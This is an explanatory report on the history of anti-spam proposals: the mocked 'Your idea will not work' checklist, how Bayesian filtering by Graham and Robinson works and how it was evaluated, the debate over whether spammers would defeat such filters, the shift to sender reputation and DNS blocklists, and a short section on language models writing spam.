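# Why Some Mocked Anti-Spam Ideas Succeeded, and What That Implies for AI Content Provenance

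## What was the spam problem, and why were proposed cures mocked?

Spam is unwanted bulk email, such as advertisements, frauds and malicious software, sent to thousands or millions of addresses. The practice is nearly as old as email. Templeton (2003), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, dated the earliest documented junk mailing to 3 May 1978, though most people first encountered spam in the mid-1990s. By the early 2000s it was a political issue in the United States. Metchis and Singleton, in a paper for the Federal Trade Commission's forum on spam, observed that everyone agreed it was a problem but there was little agreement on the best solution.

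Engineers, lawmakers, companies and many amateurs proposed cures for spam, and the people who ran mail systems mocked most of the proposals. Large mail services now use some of them on nearly every message they handle, including filters that learn from examples and records that show which servers may send mail for a domain. Others, such as postage for email, never caught on. The difference matters today because AI developers, camera makers and publishers are building systems to record the provenance of images, video, audio and text (where an item came from and how people made or edited it), and those systems meet some of the same doubts. Most of the old cures, and most of the jokes about them, depend on how email works, so that comes first.

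### How a message travels

Suppose Alice, who has an address at example.org, writes to Bob at example.com. Her mail program sends the message to her provider's outgoing server using SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), the set of commands that mail programs and servers use to exchange messages. The outgoing server then finds Bob's server using DNS (the Domain Name System), the internet's public directory. The owner of a domain name such as example.com can publish records in DNS, and any computer can look them up. One type, the MX or "mail exchanger" record, names the server that accepts mail for the domain. Alice's server looks up the MX record for example.com and connects to the server it names.

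*Technical responses to spam* (2003), a white paper from the email consultancy Taughannock Networks, describes the order in which Bob's server receives information. The server first receives the numeric internet address (the IP address) of the machine connecting to it. The connecting machine then gives a name for itself. Next it sends the "envelope", which holds a return address and the address of each recipient. Finally it sends the message itself, which consists of the headers (From, To, Subject and so on) and the body.

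A message has two sender addresses. The envelope sender, which Bob normally never sees, is the return address that the servers exchange. If Bob's mailbox is full, the failure notice goes to that address. The From address is in the headers and appears at the top of the message on Bob's screen, but it plays no part in delivery. The two often differ for good reasons. When Alice posts to a mailing list, the list's server commonly leaves her address in the From line and puts its own in the envelope, so that failure notices go to the software that manages subscriptions instead of to Alice.

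The sending machine supplies both addresses as plain text, and the original version of SMTP gives the receiving server no way to check them. The IP address is harder to fake. A commenter in Slashdot's *Spam Solutions from an Expert* (2004), a forum debate among programmers, explained that a machine cannot hold a whole connection under a false address unless it receives the replies sent to that address. But an IP address identifies only a machine, and its owner may not know what it is sending.

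Graham (2003), a programmer's survey of ways to fight spam, noted that most spammers falsified their headers to hide where the mail came from. Receiving servers could catch the crudest fakes by looking up the return address's domain in DNS and rejecting the message if the domain didn't exist. According to Taughannock Networks, this worked very well until spammers learned of it and switched to real addresses belonging to other people. Those people then received the failure notices and angry replies. Masnick (2003), in *My Short Life As An Unintentional Porn Spammer*, described being a victim of this and suggested that every outgoing email should have a verified identifier so that anyone could trace it to its original sender.

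### Signatures and false positives

The standard tool for tying data to its source is the digital signature. The signer has two mathematically related long numbers, a secret key and a public key. Signing software computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, which changes completely if even one character changes. It then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly that message. Email already had two forms of this in 2003, PGP and S/MIME. Taughannock Networks judged that the technology worked fine but that hardly anyone used it, because getting a key was inconvenient and collecting correspondents' keys was tedious. It also noted in its white paper that spammers can sign their mail too, which is true of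 every signature scheme. A valid signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer is honest.

A false positive is a legitimate item that a system wrongly flags, such as wanted mail sent to the spam folder or a real photograph that a detector calls AI-made. False positives do more damage than missed spam, since a reader can delete a missed spam in two seconds, while a lost job offer may never be noticed. If a filter misfiles one wanted message in a thousand, a person who gets twenty wanted messages a day loses one about every fifty days, and a provider that handles ten million a day loses ten thousand of them daily. Mail operators worried about this a good deal. Luce (2003), in *a note to those who would automate their rejection notices*, admitted to being "scared to death of false positives", so Luce's system sent a polite reply to every message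 its filter flagged, several thousand a day. Because many return addresses were forged, a fair number of those replies must have gone to strangers.

### Why spam paid

Spam persists mostly because even a very low response rate can be profitable. A spammer makes money whenever the response rate multiplied by the profit per response exceeds the cost of sending one message. On a flat-rate internet connection, that cost is almost nothing. Templeton, in *Top Mistakes of some anti-spam advocates*, put the cost of one additional email at "really zero".

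That allows the response rate r to be very small. One of the Slashdot commenters in 2004 assumed it was a fraction of a percent. Researchers later measured an actual campaign and found a rate of less than 0.00001%, or under one response for every ten million messages, as Techdirt's *The Best Way To Stop Spam* (2008) reported. Suppose each response is worth $50, a figure invented for illustration. At one response in ten million, a million messages bring in $5, so the campaign is profitable as long as they cost less than that to send. If each of the ten million messages takes its recipient two seconds to delete, the public spends more than 5,500 hours deleting spam that earns the spammer $50.

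Filters change r, but the spammer can change the other quantities. A filter that stops nine messages in ten cuts r by a factor of ten, and the spammer can restore the income by sending ten times as many. *Spam*, an extract in Scientific American from a book by the media historian Finn Brunton, describes two further responses. Spammers raised v by moving from sales that earned $5 or $10 to frauds that could net many thousands. They lowered c with botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose owners pay for the electricity and the connection. According to *Slicing Up Spam*, Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos estimated in 2004 that 30% of the world's spam came from hijacked PCs.

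The same arithmetic explains why certain cures kept coming back. If every email cost one cent, the million messages that earn $5 would cost $10,000 to send, and spam would end. It would also end if nobody ever bought from a spammer. The arithmetic is correct, but neither proposal explains how to collect the cent from senders all over the world or how to dissuade the one person in ten million who would otherwise reply. *Spam: "Why Can't You Just..."*, a blog post from September 2003 cited below as *Spam* (2003), complained that the penny-per-email idea had appeared more than once in technical forums, although anyone who knew how email worked "would spill their beer laughing". The post attributed such ideas to the complexity of the field and said the people who had them were probably not stupid.

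### "Your idea will not work"

Much of the mockery came as a mock rejection letter with boxes to tick, *Why Your Anti-Spam Solution Won't Work*. It begins "Your post advocates a", followed by four choices (technical, legislative, market-based and vigilante) and the verdict "Your idea will not work." Below that are 49 possible objections under three headings and a choice of three closing insults. A reader who saw another proposed cure on a mailing list could reply by pasting in the form and ticking a few boxes.

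Most of the forty-nine fall into five kinds, though the form itself has them in no such order.

Some proposed cures work only if everyone adopts them at once. The checklist boxes for this objection include "Requires immediate total cooperation from everybody at once", "Lack of centrally controlling authority for email" and "Huge existing software investment in SMTP". For example, a mailbox provider cannot reject mail that lacks a new mark of legitimacy until nearly all honest senders use the mark, but senders gain little by adding it until providers reject unmarked mail. No one owns email, so no one can order everyone to switch on the same day.

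Another group of objections concerns attackers who adapt, such as "Eternal arms race involved in all filtering approaches" and "It will stop spam for two weeks and then we'll be stuck with it". The second is sharper, because a defence still takes resources to run after spammers have found a way round it. The DNS test on return addresses went roughly that way, although it used so few resources that keeping it did no harm. "Armies of worm riddled broadband-connected Windows boxes" also belongs here, because a hijacked PC sends from a real person's connection and can use that person's computing time to do any computation required of senders.

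Other boxes, such as "Users of email will not put up with it" and "Requires too much cooperation from spammers", are for cures that nobody has a reason to deploy. These objections differ from the need for universal adoption. A scheme might work well with ten participants and still attract none, because the people who would have to do the work would not get the benefit.

Several more objections concerned harm to legitimate mail. "Mailing lists and other legitimate email uses would be affected" was a constant complaint, since a list server, like a spammer, sends the same text to thousands of people, often with an envelope sender that differs from the From address. "Many email users cannot afford to lose business or alienate potential employers" describes the problem of false positives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this objection in earnest in EFF (2004),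 warning that costly certification and the blocking of uncertified mail could leave noncommercial mailing lists undelivered.

The last kind of objection is that a cure violates a principle. Examples are "Sending email should be free", "I don't want the government reading my email", and a question about why anyone should trust the inventor's servers. The form has a separate heading for philosophical objections, but the items under it are mixed. One of them, "Countermeasures must work if phased in gradually", is a practical requirement and probably the most useful line on the form.

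A few boxes, on jurisdiction and on finding the culprit, apply only to laws and fit none of these groups well. Others, such as "Bad people" and "Extreme profitability of spam", are true of any anti-spam proposal. The form also includes both "Blacklists suck" and "Whitelists suck", which reject opposite approaches. A critic could therefore fill it in against any idea, good or bad, so a completed copy was weak evidence against the idea by itself. It mattered which boxes the critic had ticked and whether they were true of the scheme.

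The form's author is uncertain. Dave Crocker, an engineer who helped write email's early standards, credits the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow in two mailing-list messages, one to network operators (Crocker, 2014) and one to internet historians (*History of the Economics of the Internet?*, Crocker, 2026). Both link to a copy on Doctorow's website. Doctorow's own retrospective, *This Day in Blogging History* (Doctorow, 2014), lists a "Crackpot spam-solution checklist" among the blog's old items, but this doesn't establish that he wrote it. In *One or more of the following may apply to your particular idea*, a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, brainwane (2024) instead names a user called lapsed.catholic, who posted the form in a Slashdot thread in 2003 and mentioned as one inspiration a form letter for people with faulty proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Final Ultimate Solution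 to the Spam Problem (FUSSP) Response*, another copy, also gives Slashdot as its source. The widely read copy quoted above is headed "unknown author, circa 2000".

The date, at least, is wrong for the text as it stands. The preamble includes a joke that an idea's flaws "used to vary from state to state before a bad federal law was passed". This almost certainly refers to the CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003, the first US federal law on unsolicited commercial email, which came into force on 1 January 2004 according to SCL's *Opening up the CAN-SPAM Act* (2004). The Act let businesses send such mail until the recipient opted out, and it overrode many state laws. Anti-spam campaigners disliked it, and one box on the form reads "Any scheme based on opt-out is unacceptable". An earlier version without the joke may well have existed, which would fit a first appearance on Slashdot during 2003. The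 Slashdot story looks somewhat likelier than the Doctorow one, but it rests on one person's account two decades later.

### Schryver's list and the FUSSP

Vernon Schryver, who ran the software firm Rhyolite, wrote the other famous piece of mockery, *You Might Be An Anti-Spam Kook If*, with apologies to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. Boing Boing's *You Might Be An Anti-Spam Kook If…* (2003) reprinted part of it on 19 September 2003, so it predates the surviving text of the form. Kristoff (2026), replying to Crocker on the historians' list, also suspected that Schryver's piece came first.

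Schryver mocks people who think they have just discovered the FUSSP, the "Final Ultimate Solution to the Spam Problem". Schryver says each item on the list came from the words or actions of people who had presented such a discovery to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes email's technical standards, or to a similar audience. Some items are about ignorance. In one, the inventor doubts that SMTP envelopes exist "because email doesn't involve paper". In another, the inventor set out to find the FUSSP after concluding that no available tool could catch over 99% of spam with under 0.1% false positives, which is funny only if the experts believed their tools already could. Another item is about people who think it is a bug that SMTP accepts mail from strangers, when this was one of the main purposes of the design.

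The better items are about adoption, and they are more precise than the form. One describes an inventor who sees no problem with a cure that works only after more than 60% of the world's mail servers have installed it. Others describe inventors who think that publishing a standard or passing a law completes the job, or who see no difference between implementing an idea, which means writing the software, and deploying it, which means getting other people to run it. Perhaps the most useful item describes a FUSSP that depends on spammers or recipients "changing their behavior without any immediate gain", which is also true of many ideas whose inventors were neither ignorant nor vain.

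### How serious was the mockery?

Critics mocked ideas in many ways, and some of it was joking among friends. In the 2009 Slashdot thread *Name and Shame Spam Senders With OpenBSD*, someone replied with the form, the "vigilante" box ticked, and readers voted the reply funny. Crocker thought the form was meant as humour, but good enough that "some of us have used it seriously". Engineers still do. In May 2026 Karl Auer asked an Australian network operators' list for an article he half remembered, "serious, though humorously written", that people could point to whenever someone proposed another anti-spam idea. Smith (2026), in *Seeking article on unworkable anti-spam solutions*, supplied a link within five minutes.

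Other arguments were serious and sometimes bad-tempered. Readers of the Linux news site LWN (2004) fought over plans to rebuild email around central servers and paid certificates. One reader listed several such plans alongside the option of letting spam waste 82% of bandwidth, and an opponent replied that the wasted bandwidth was the least evil on the list. In *;login:*, a magazine for system administrators, Josephsen and Blosser urged colleagues to get good filters running before chasing "the next shiny idea" that would remove some of email's core functionality.

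Some critics were experts who had studied a proposal and thought it could not work. The Taughannock Networks paper reviewed about a dozen approaches in neutral prose and found many of them somewhat effective, but it singled out electronic postage as an idea for which nobody had devised a workable scheme and probably nobody would. John Levine, who wrote the firm's companion paper on postage, had not changed his mind 23 years later. In the same discussion as Crocker, Levine (2026) called it one of those "superficially appealing bad ideas that just won't go away".

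The form's tone had drawbacks. In the MetaFilter discussion that brainwane started, one participant recalled reading the form years earlier and concluding that spam must be unsolvable, and was glad that others had kept working on it. Another defended the form because new people kept proposing the same ten "common sense" solutions, and nobody could answer them all individually. Both seem right. The form saved experts time, but bad ideas and decent ideas at an early stage got the same brusque reply.

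"Your idea will not work" can mean that the idea won't end spam, which is true of everything anyone has tried. Taughannock Networks doubted in 2003 that any technical approaches, "individually or in combination", would amount to a solution. The phrase can also mean that the idea will be useless or that no one will adopt it, and that prediction can turn out false. In this report, success means wide and continuing use that does useful work, even if the job is smaller than the one first promised. By this definition, a technique that most large mailbox providers run every day to catch forged senders is a success, though spam still arrives, while an elegant scheme that a few thousand enthusiasts once installed is not.

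## Why did Bayesian filtering outlast predictions that spammers would defeat it?

The mock rejection form objected that all filters start an endless arms race, which was a fair criticism in 2002, when most filters used hand-written rules. A programmer who noticed that spam often began "Dear Friend" wrote a rule for it, and spammers, who could download the same filter, edited their messages until they passed. A Bayesian filter instead learns how strongly each word indicates spam from mail already sorted into spam and non-spam, and combines those weights into a probability for each new message. Several well-informed people expected spammers to beat it as well.

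The version of Bayesian filtering that caught on came from the programmer Paul Graham. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes about six months spent on rules before Graham tried statistics. One rule looked very promising because the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of Graham's spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the good mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch, because stricter rules produced more false positives.

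### The algorithm

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The program cuts each message, hidden headers and formatting code included, into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how often each token occurs in each pile. If a token occurs b times across B spam messages and g times across G good ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + g/G)

Graham's *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 good messages. Its spam probability is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971.

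The version in the August essay was deliberately biased towards letting mail through. Graham doubled every count from good mail, which would lower the probability for "cash" to 0.943. The program also ignored tokens with a combined count below five, assigned 0.4 to words it had not seen before, and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Graham chose most of these settings by trial and error.

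When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

p = Πpᵢ / (Πpᵢ + Π(1−pᵢ))

Π means "multiply all of these together". If only three words count, with probabilities 0.97, 0.9 and 0.2, their product is 0.1746, and the product of their complements (0.03, 0.1 and 0.8) is 0.0024. The result is 0.1746 / (0.1746 + 0.0024), or about 0.986. Graham's filter treated anything over 0.9 as spam.

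In terms of odds, a word at 0.97 multiplies the odds of spam by about 32 and a word at 0.9 multiplies them by 9, while a word at 0.2 divides them by 4, so the odds end up near 73 to 1. A word at 0.5 changes nothing. A fourth word at 0.01, such as a friend's surname that has never appeared in spam, divides the odds by 99. The probability of spam then drops to about 0.42, and the message goes to the inbox.

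Evidence that a message is legitimate counts as much as evidence that it is spam, and a person writing rules would not have thought of some of this evidence. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The word "describe" appeared in none of Graham's 4,000 spams. Graham wrote a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, so "Lisp" worked as a kind of password for getting through the filter.

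### Was it really Bayesian?

Gary Robinson, who ran a company specialising in internet trust and reputation, objected that the filtering method worked well enough but didn't seem to have anything Bayesian about it. michaeld passed the objection on to Slashdot's readers in September 2002 in *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering*.

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability from evidence. It needs a starting probability, here the share of all mail that is spam, which Graham's formula leaves out. Graham (2003) defended the formula in *Better Bayesian Filtering* as a degenerate case of Bayes' rule that depends on two assumptions. The first is that half of all mail is spam, which makes the starting probabilities cancel out. Graham preferred this assumption because the true share varied so much from hour to hour. The second is that words occur independently of one another, which is plainly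 false of "sex" and "sexy". Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* admitted this, but said that there is a long tradition of ignoring the problem, called "naive" Bayes, and that it works pretty well in practice.

Robinson had a better point about rare words. If a word has occurred in one message, and that message was spam, the raw formula gives it a probability of 1, which nobody should believe. Graham's fix was crude: ignore the word until its fifth appearance, then jump to 0.99. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed blending the data with a prior guess:

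f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of messages containing the word, p is the raw probability, x is the guess for a word with no history, and s is the weight of that guess. With Robinson's suggested starting values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word seen only in spam scores 0.75 after one message, 0.92 after five and 0.95 after ten. This adjustment is properly Bayesian, and it consistently made classification more reliable in testing.

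Robinson also replaced the combining formula with a statistical test that runs twice, once for signs of spam and once for signs of legitimate mail. When a friend forwards a spam with a comment attached, both kinds of evidence are strong. Graham's formula tends to give such a message a score near 0 or 1, while Robinson's gives one near 0.5. The free filter SpamBayes marked these messages as uncertain so that the user could check them. Bogofilter, another free filter, also adopted Robinson's mathematics. All of these filters were called "Bayesian", even though their formulas differed from Graham's.

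### Why it had not caught on in 1998

Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin published a Bayesian spam filter in 1998, before Graham's, and so did a group at Microsoft Research. Pantel and Lin's filter caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, while Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03%. Someone who gets twenty wanted messages a day would lose one about every four days with the first filter, and at most one every five months or so with the second. Graham thought many people would reject the first and accept the second, which seems right.

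In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham offered five reasons for the gap between his results and Pantel and Lin's, though he had not rerun their filter. They trained it on very little mail, 160 spams and 466 good messages. They ignored the headers, which Graham thought mattered most, though he had made the same mistake in his own first filters. They merged related words such as "mailing" and "mailed". They used every word in the message instead of the fifteen most telling, so the innocent words in a long, chatty spam could outweigh the incriminating ones. And they did not bias the calculation against false positives.

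Graham's numbers also need some caution. "Under 0.03%" meant no false positives in about 4,000 good messages, where a single one would have made the rate about 0.025%. By January 2003 the filter had produced five in about 7,740, or 0.06%, not counting a few that Graham considered doubtful. It flagged one of the five, a message from Egypt in capital letters, because it resembled a Nigerian fraud. The test mail was Graham's own, and Graham worried in the FAQ that a programmer's mail "might just be especially easy to filter".

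Some users would not accept any false positives. *Learning Spam*, a 2003 paper, reported a reply from that year's spam conference at MIT and argued that an absolute ban makes sense only if losing a message does infinite harm, which it doesn't. People also lose wanted mail without a filter. One man, whose mailbox became the best early test of Bayesian filtering, began filtering in 2002 because he had overlooked two important messages in bursts of spam.

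### The test and the quarrel over it

In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested six free spam filters on all the email that one man, "X", received between August 2003 and March 2004. Of the 49,086 messages, 82% were spam. The filters processed the messages in their original order. Each had to classify a message, then got the right answer before the next one arrived. Cormack and Lynam ran SpamAssassin, which combined hand-written rules with a learning component, in several configurations to compare its two parts.

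| Filter | Good mail lost | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, rules only | 0.19% | 9.49% |
| SpamAssassin, learning part only | 0.17% | 2.10% |
| SpamAssassin, both, with user corrections | 0.07% | 1.51% |
| Bogofilter | 0.08% | 6.63% |
| SpamProbe | 0.34% | 1.03% |
| DSPAM | 1.28% | 1.98% |
| CRM114 | 3.26% | 0.99% |

The last four are pure learning filters. Overall, Cormack and Lynam concluded that such software could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of good mail, which cut X's spam from about 150 messages a day to about two. The good mail lost was mostly advertising, news digests, list mail and receipts, and the best filters lost no personal messages.

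The rules-only filter missed about 7.7% of spam at the start and 11.4% at the end, so spam was getting harder to catch. The learning filters did not get worse over the same period. Cormack and Lynam tested X's mail again more than two years later and still found no sign that spammers were adapting well enough to defeat the learning filters.

Jonathan Zdziarski, who wrote DSPAM, responded angrily to an earlier draft in *Response to Gordon Cormack's Study of Spam Detection* (2004). He complained that the testers had used an old version of DSPAM, configured it wrongly and started measuring before the filter had learned anything. He also objected that X was not a typical user, having kept one address for twenty years and received an abnormal amount of spam. SpamAssassin had initially sorted the test mail, which Zdziarski thought was bound to bias the results in its favor.

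Some of this holds up. DSPAM missed about 7% of spam at the start of the run and 0.23% by the end, the lowest final rate of any filter, so starting empty did hurt its average. But it was still losing about 1% of good mail at the end, which most people would mind more than missed spam. The point about sorting is weaker against the 2006 version of the study, because X re-examined every message that any filter had apparently misjudged and repeated this until nothing changed, though this would not have caught an error that all the filters shared.

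One man's mailbox could not be made typical, so later tests used more mailboxes. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which sets standard tests for software that searches or sorts text, added a spam contest in 2005. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) reported on 53 filters from 17 organisations and 318,482 messages. The second round's baseline, described in Cormack's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), kept the instant corrections that Zdziarski had also called unrealistic. But the dispute was about which filter was best, and Zdziarski agreed that all of them "did very well".

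### Bowers's prediction

In November 2002, when few people had a Bayesian filter, the programmer Jeremy Bowers predicted in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* that such filters would fail. He accepted nearly everything Graham said about current spam and expected the new filters to block 90% of it or more at first. But he thought spammers would then train filters of their own and rewrite each message until it passed. A message can get past a rule-based filter just by avoiding the rules, but one that gets past a Bayesian filter has no suspicious words left, so it will probably get past every other filter, and a person skimming subject lines won't spot it either. Bowers's example was a short reply about "the proposal" with a link in it. A user who marks such a message as spam trains the filter to treat ordinary phrases as suspicious, and the filter then starts to throw away ordinary mail.

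Bowers predicted that less than a year after wide deployment, Bayesian filters would "no longer work". Bowers also thought automatic filtering could advance no further, and that only paid email or networks of trusted senders would be left.

Graham had foreseen much the same message, a line of neutral text and a link, and called it the spam of the future. They disagreed about what would follow. Graham thought bland spam would get too few replies to be profitable. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?* (Tsai, 2002) took Graham's side, though Michael Tsai, who wrote the filter SpamSieve, agreed that spam was bound to get harder to detect. Tsai had needed to read and understand only about two of the last hundred thousand spams received to be sure they were spam.

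The most common reply to Bowers was that each person's filter is trained on that person's own mail. The blogger Jerry Kindall pointed out that a spammer who beats his own filter has not beaten anyone else's, because other people's filters have learned the names of their friends and the subjects they discuss. Bowers answered in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two* that all filters for the same language have a large common core, and guessed that a message written to pass an average filter would pass a personal one at least 80% to 90% of the time. Personal words help a filter recognize good mail, but they don't help it catch spam made entirely of bland words. A filter sensitive enough to catch that spam will also flag good mail.

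This seems mathematically correct. If every word in a message has a spam probability near 0.5, Graham's formula gives a result near 0.5, for Kindall and everyone else.

Spammers' actual attacks were much cruder. In September 2002, LWN reader guybar (2002) asked in *Bayesian Spam avoidance possible hole* what would stop spammers from attaching a serious article to their pitch. Spammers did try this, and they also added random words, but a year after his first essay Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that neither trick worked very well. Words picked at random are about as likely to occur in good mail as in spam. An article doesn't look like spam, but it doesn't look like the recipient's mail either, so it hardly changes the score. Misspelling words backfired because honest correspondents don't write "V1agra", which had a spam probability of 0.9998 in Graham's filter, compared with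 0.9848 for "Viagra".

Bowers, who had predicted that spammers would defeat Bayesian filters, conceded in *Bayesian Filters* that they were still working after six months of what might count as wide use, and admitted to having seriously overestimated the intelligence of spammers. Then in 2006 Kindall wrote that the statistical filter in the mail program Thunderbird worked better than the SpamAssassin filter on the server, and Bowers gave up the prediction in *The War On Spam - I Was Wrong*. Bowers still doubted that filters could withstand a well-designed attack, but had never seen one. Bowers attributed this to a world of "decidedly less than theoretically optimal spammers", since anyone clever enough to break the filters could earn more in a legal job.

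So the retraction was about people. The argument would come back to life if something made spammers more capable without making them more employable.

Graham also wrongly expected good filters to end spam. One spammer Graham cited charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, a service that would be worth only $220 if the response rate fell a hundredfold. According to the FAQ, spammers could not make up for this by sending more because they "already operate at capacity", but botnets soon removed that limit. Graham had estimated a response rate of at most 15 per million, more than 150 times the rate researchers later measured in one campaign. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different campaigns, but spam clearly survived a large drop in its response rate.

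### Torvalds's objection

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was no more impressed after four years of results. The Linux kernel developers' mailing list was using Bogofilter, and some messages were getting stuck. In *Re: Spam, bogofilter, etc*, Torvalds (2006) called Bayesian filtering flawed as a concept and "trivial to get around". Torvalds thought word statistics could add a few points to a larger score, as in SpamAssassin, but should never decide alone. For a yes-or-no test, Torvalds preferred a firm rule, such as refusing mail from machines that their domain had not registered as mail servers.

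John Graham-Cumming (2006), who followed research on attacks against such filters, curtly asked in the same thread whether Torvalds had read any of that research or was relying on a university project from more than ten years before. Hafting (2006), another participant, conceded that the concept might be flawed but said it "works remarkably well anyway" with monthly retraining on the twenty or so messages that the filter could not classify.

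Cormack (2006) argued that a hard yes-or-no test has an error rate like any other test, and that Torvalds had not given one. Such a test also carries less information than a score, which shows how confident the judgement is. Cormack also said that SpamAssassin did better with its hand-written rules removed. The table above does not support that, because in X's mail the combination beat the learning part alone on both measures. So Torvalds was right that word statistics work best as one part of a filter, but he underestimated how much they contribute, since the learning part alone missed less than a quarter as much spam as the rules alone.

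### What the large providers kept

Graham wanted everyone to have a personal filter, which the user would train with two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Large companies took up statistical filtering quickly. By the end of 2002 Apple and MSN had such filters, and AOL was reportedly testing one, which it released the next year. But Graham saw early that personal training had a weakness, because the fifteen people in a million who answer spam are probably the same people who won't bother to train a filter. He advised AOL and Microsoft to start everyone on a filter built from mail that all their users had sorted.

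That is much closer to how the big mailbox providers work now. The "report spam" button in a webmail service is Graham's second delete button, and each press gives the provider an example for a model that serves all its customers. Graham had counted on differences between users' filters to slow spammers down, since nobody could test a message against all of them. A shared filter gives up that protection but learns much faster. Graham had suggested filtering as late as possible, when the user checks for mail, because by then thousands of other people would probably have seen the same message.

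The formula in *A Plan for Spam* has mostly fallen out of use. In the 2005 TREC tests, a filter by two Slovenian researchers got some of the best results using data compression, on the principle that a new spam compresses better alongside old spam than alongside good mail. Large providers have since moved to neural networks that use far more than words, including scores based on who sent the mail. They kept the essay's procedure, in which people sort mail, a program works out what distinguishes spam from good mail, and the program does this again when spam changes.

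### Spam written by language models

In 2003 Graham listed the ways to get past a Bayesian filter and thought only one was likely to work: rewriting the pitch in less spammy language. Spam software couldn't do this, and most spammers lacked the skill. "It would take AI to do that," Graham wrote. Language models now do it for almost nothing, and they can word the message differently for each recipient. That removes Bowers's reason for the retraction, because a spammer no longer has to be clever to write like an ordinary correspondent.

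It also weakens two of Graham's other defences. Graham had argued that spammers would need a constant supply of new euphemisms because the filter would learn each one, but a language model can keep producing them. He had also expected bland wording to cut the response rate. That was plausible for pills and mortgages, which spammers have to advertise, but a fraudster posing as a colleague wants a bland message. Personal vocabulary also protects less than it did. Bowers had noticed in 2002 that a spammer who knew enough about someone could guess some of the words their filter counted as signs of legitimate mail, and a program can now collect such details from public pages and put them in a natural sentence.

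So Bowers's argument probably does now apply to filters that look only at words. Retraining helps only where machine-written spam differs from good mail, and much good mail is now machine-written too. A filter that penalised the style of machine-written text would produce many false positives.

Two parts of the argument have aged badly. Bowers thought nothing could improve on Bayesian statistics because no program could understand what a message meant. Tsai called spam detection in general "AI-complete", meaning as hard as artificial intelligence itself, which in 2002 sounded like a reason for pessimism. The models that generate bland spam can also interpret it, and can recognize a request for a bank transfer however politely it is worded. Analyzing a message this way takes far more computation than counting words, so it makes most sense for doubtful cases. Richard Jowsey's death2spam took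 a similar approach by 2003, fetching the web pages behind links only when a message was borderline.

The other reason is that Bowers was thinking mainly about text. A message also has to come from some machine and, usually, lead to some website. Graham found in 2003 that headers alone would be enough to catch most spam at the time, and that about 95% of it contained a web address. Better prose doesn't remove the need for either. A language model can write a convincing note from a supplier, but it can't give the sending server a history of sending wanted mail.

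Repeating Cormack and Lynam's test on present-day mail would show how much less useful words have become for identifying spam. In 2003 and 2004, the rules-only filter became less accurate over eight months while the learning filters held steady. If a filter that learns only from text now declines as the rules-only filter did, Bowers correctly predicted how such filters would fail, but about twenty years too early.

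## How did sender reputation become central to spam filtering?

Spammers can reword a message for free, but IP addresses and domain names cost money, so mail operators kept records of which ones had sent spam. At first they shared lists of bad IP addresses, and later each large provider calculated scores for senders from its own users' reports. Hearn (2014), who had spent several years on Gmail's abuse team, estimated that scores for the sending IP address and for the domains in a message's links caught perhaps 90% of spam or more. He wrote, in a message to a mailing list about encrypted messaging, that analysis of the text caught comparatively little.

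### Shared blocklists

A blocklist is a published list of IP addresses that the publisher thinks nobody should accept mail from. The first ones listed open relays, which were mail servers that forwarded messages from anyone to anyone and so let spammers hide where their mail came from. According to the talk *The Death of Decentralization in SMTP* (2022), administrators began putting their lists in DNS, where any mail server could look them up. One of the earliest was the Realtime Blackhole List, run by the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

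Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to Bob's server, and Bob uses a list published at bl.example.net. DNS names run from specific to general, so Bob's server reverses the four numbers and looks up 99.2.0.192.bl.example.net. If the list includes that address, DNS returns a dummy result, typically 127.0.0.2, and the server refuses the mail before receiving any of it. If no such name exists, the message goes on to the next test. Bob can use the list without agreement from senders or other receivers, and it helps him from the first day.

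By 2003 there were hundreds of blocklists, because anyone with an old PC and a permanent connection could run one. Taughannock Networks thought that rarely more than a dozen had enough users for the senders they listed to notice. Some used mechanical tests, such as trying to send a message through a suspected open relay, and the well-run ones stopped a lot of spam with few false positives. SpamCop compared complaints about an address with the legitimate mail sent from it. This found new spammers very quickly but often blocked wanted mail, because the complaints had little quality control.

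Other lists, including the MAPS one, depended on their maintainers' opinions. The Spamhaus Block List, probably the most widely used in 2003, tried to avoid listing a spammer's neighbours. SPEWS deliberately extended its listings to neighbouring addresses, presumably so that innocent customers would put pressure on the internet provider they shared with the spammer. Its maintainers were anonymous, so a small business listed this way had nobody to write to.

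Some companies on the lists sued. MAPS was so certain of its right to publish that it put up a page explaining how to sue it. Media3, a web host, sued after MAPS listed address ranges shared by many blameless customers, and in January 2001 a federal judge refused to order MAPS to remove the listings while the case continued. In 2006 the marketing firm e360 won $11.7 million from Spamhaus, which had stopped defending the case, but two appeals reduced the award to $3.

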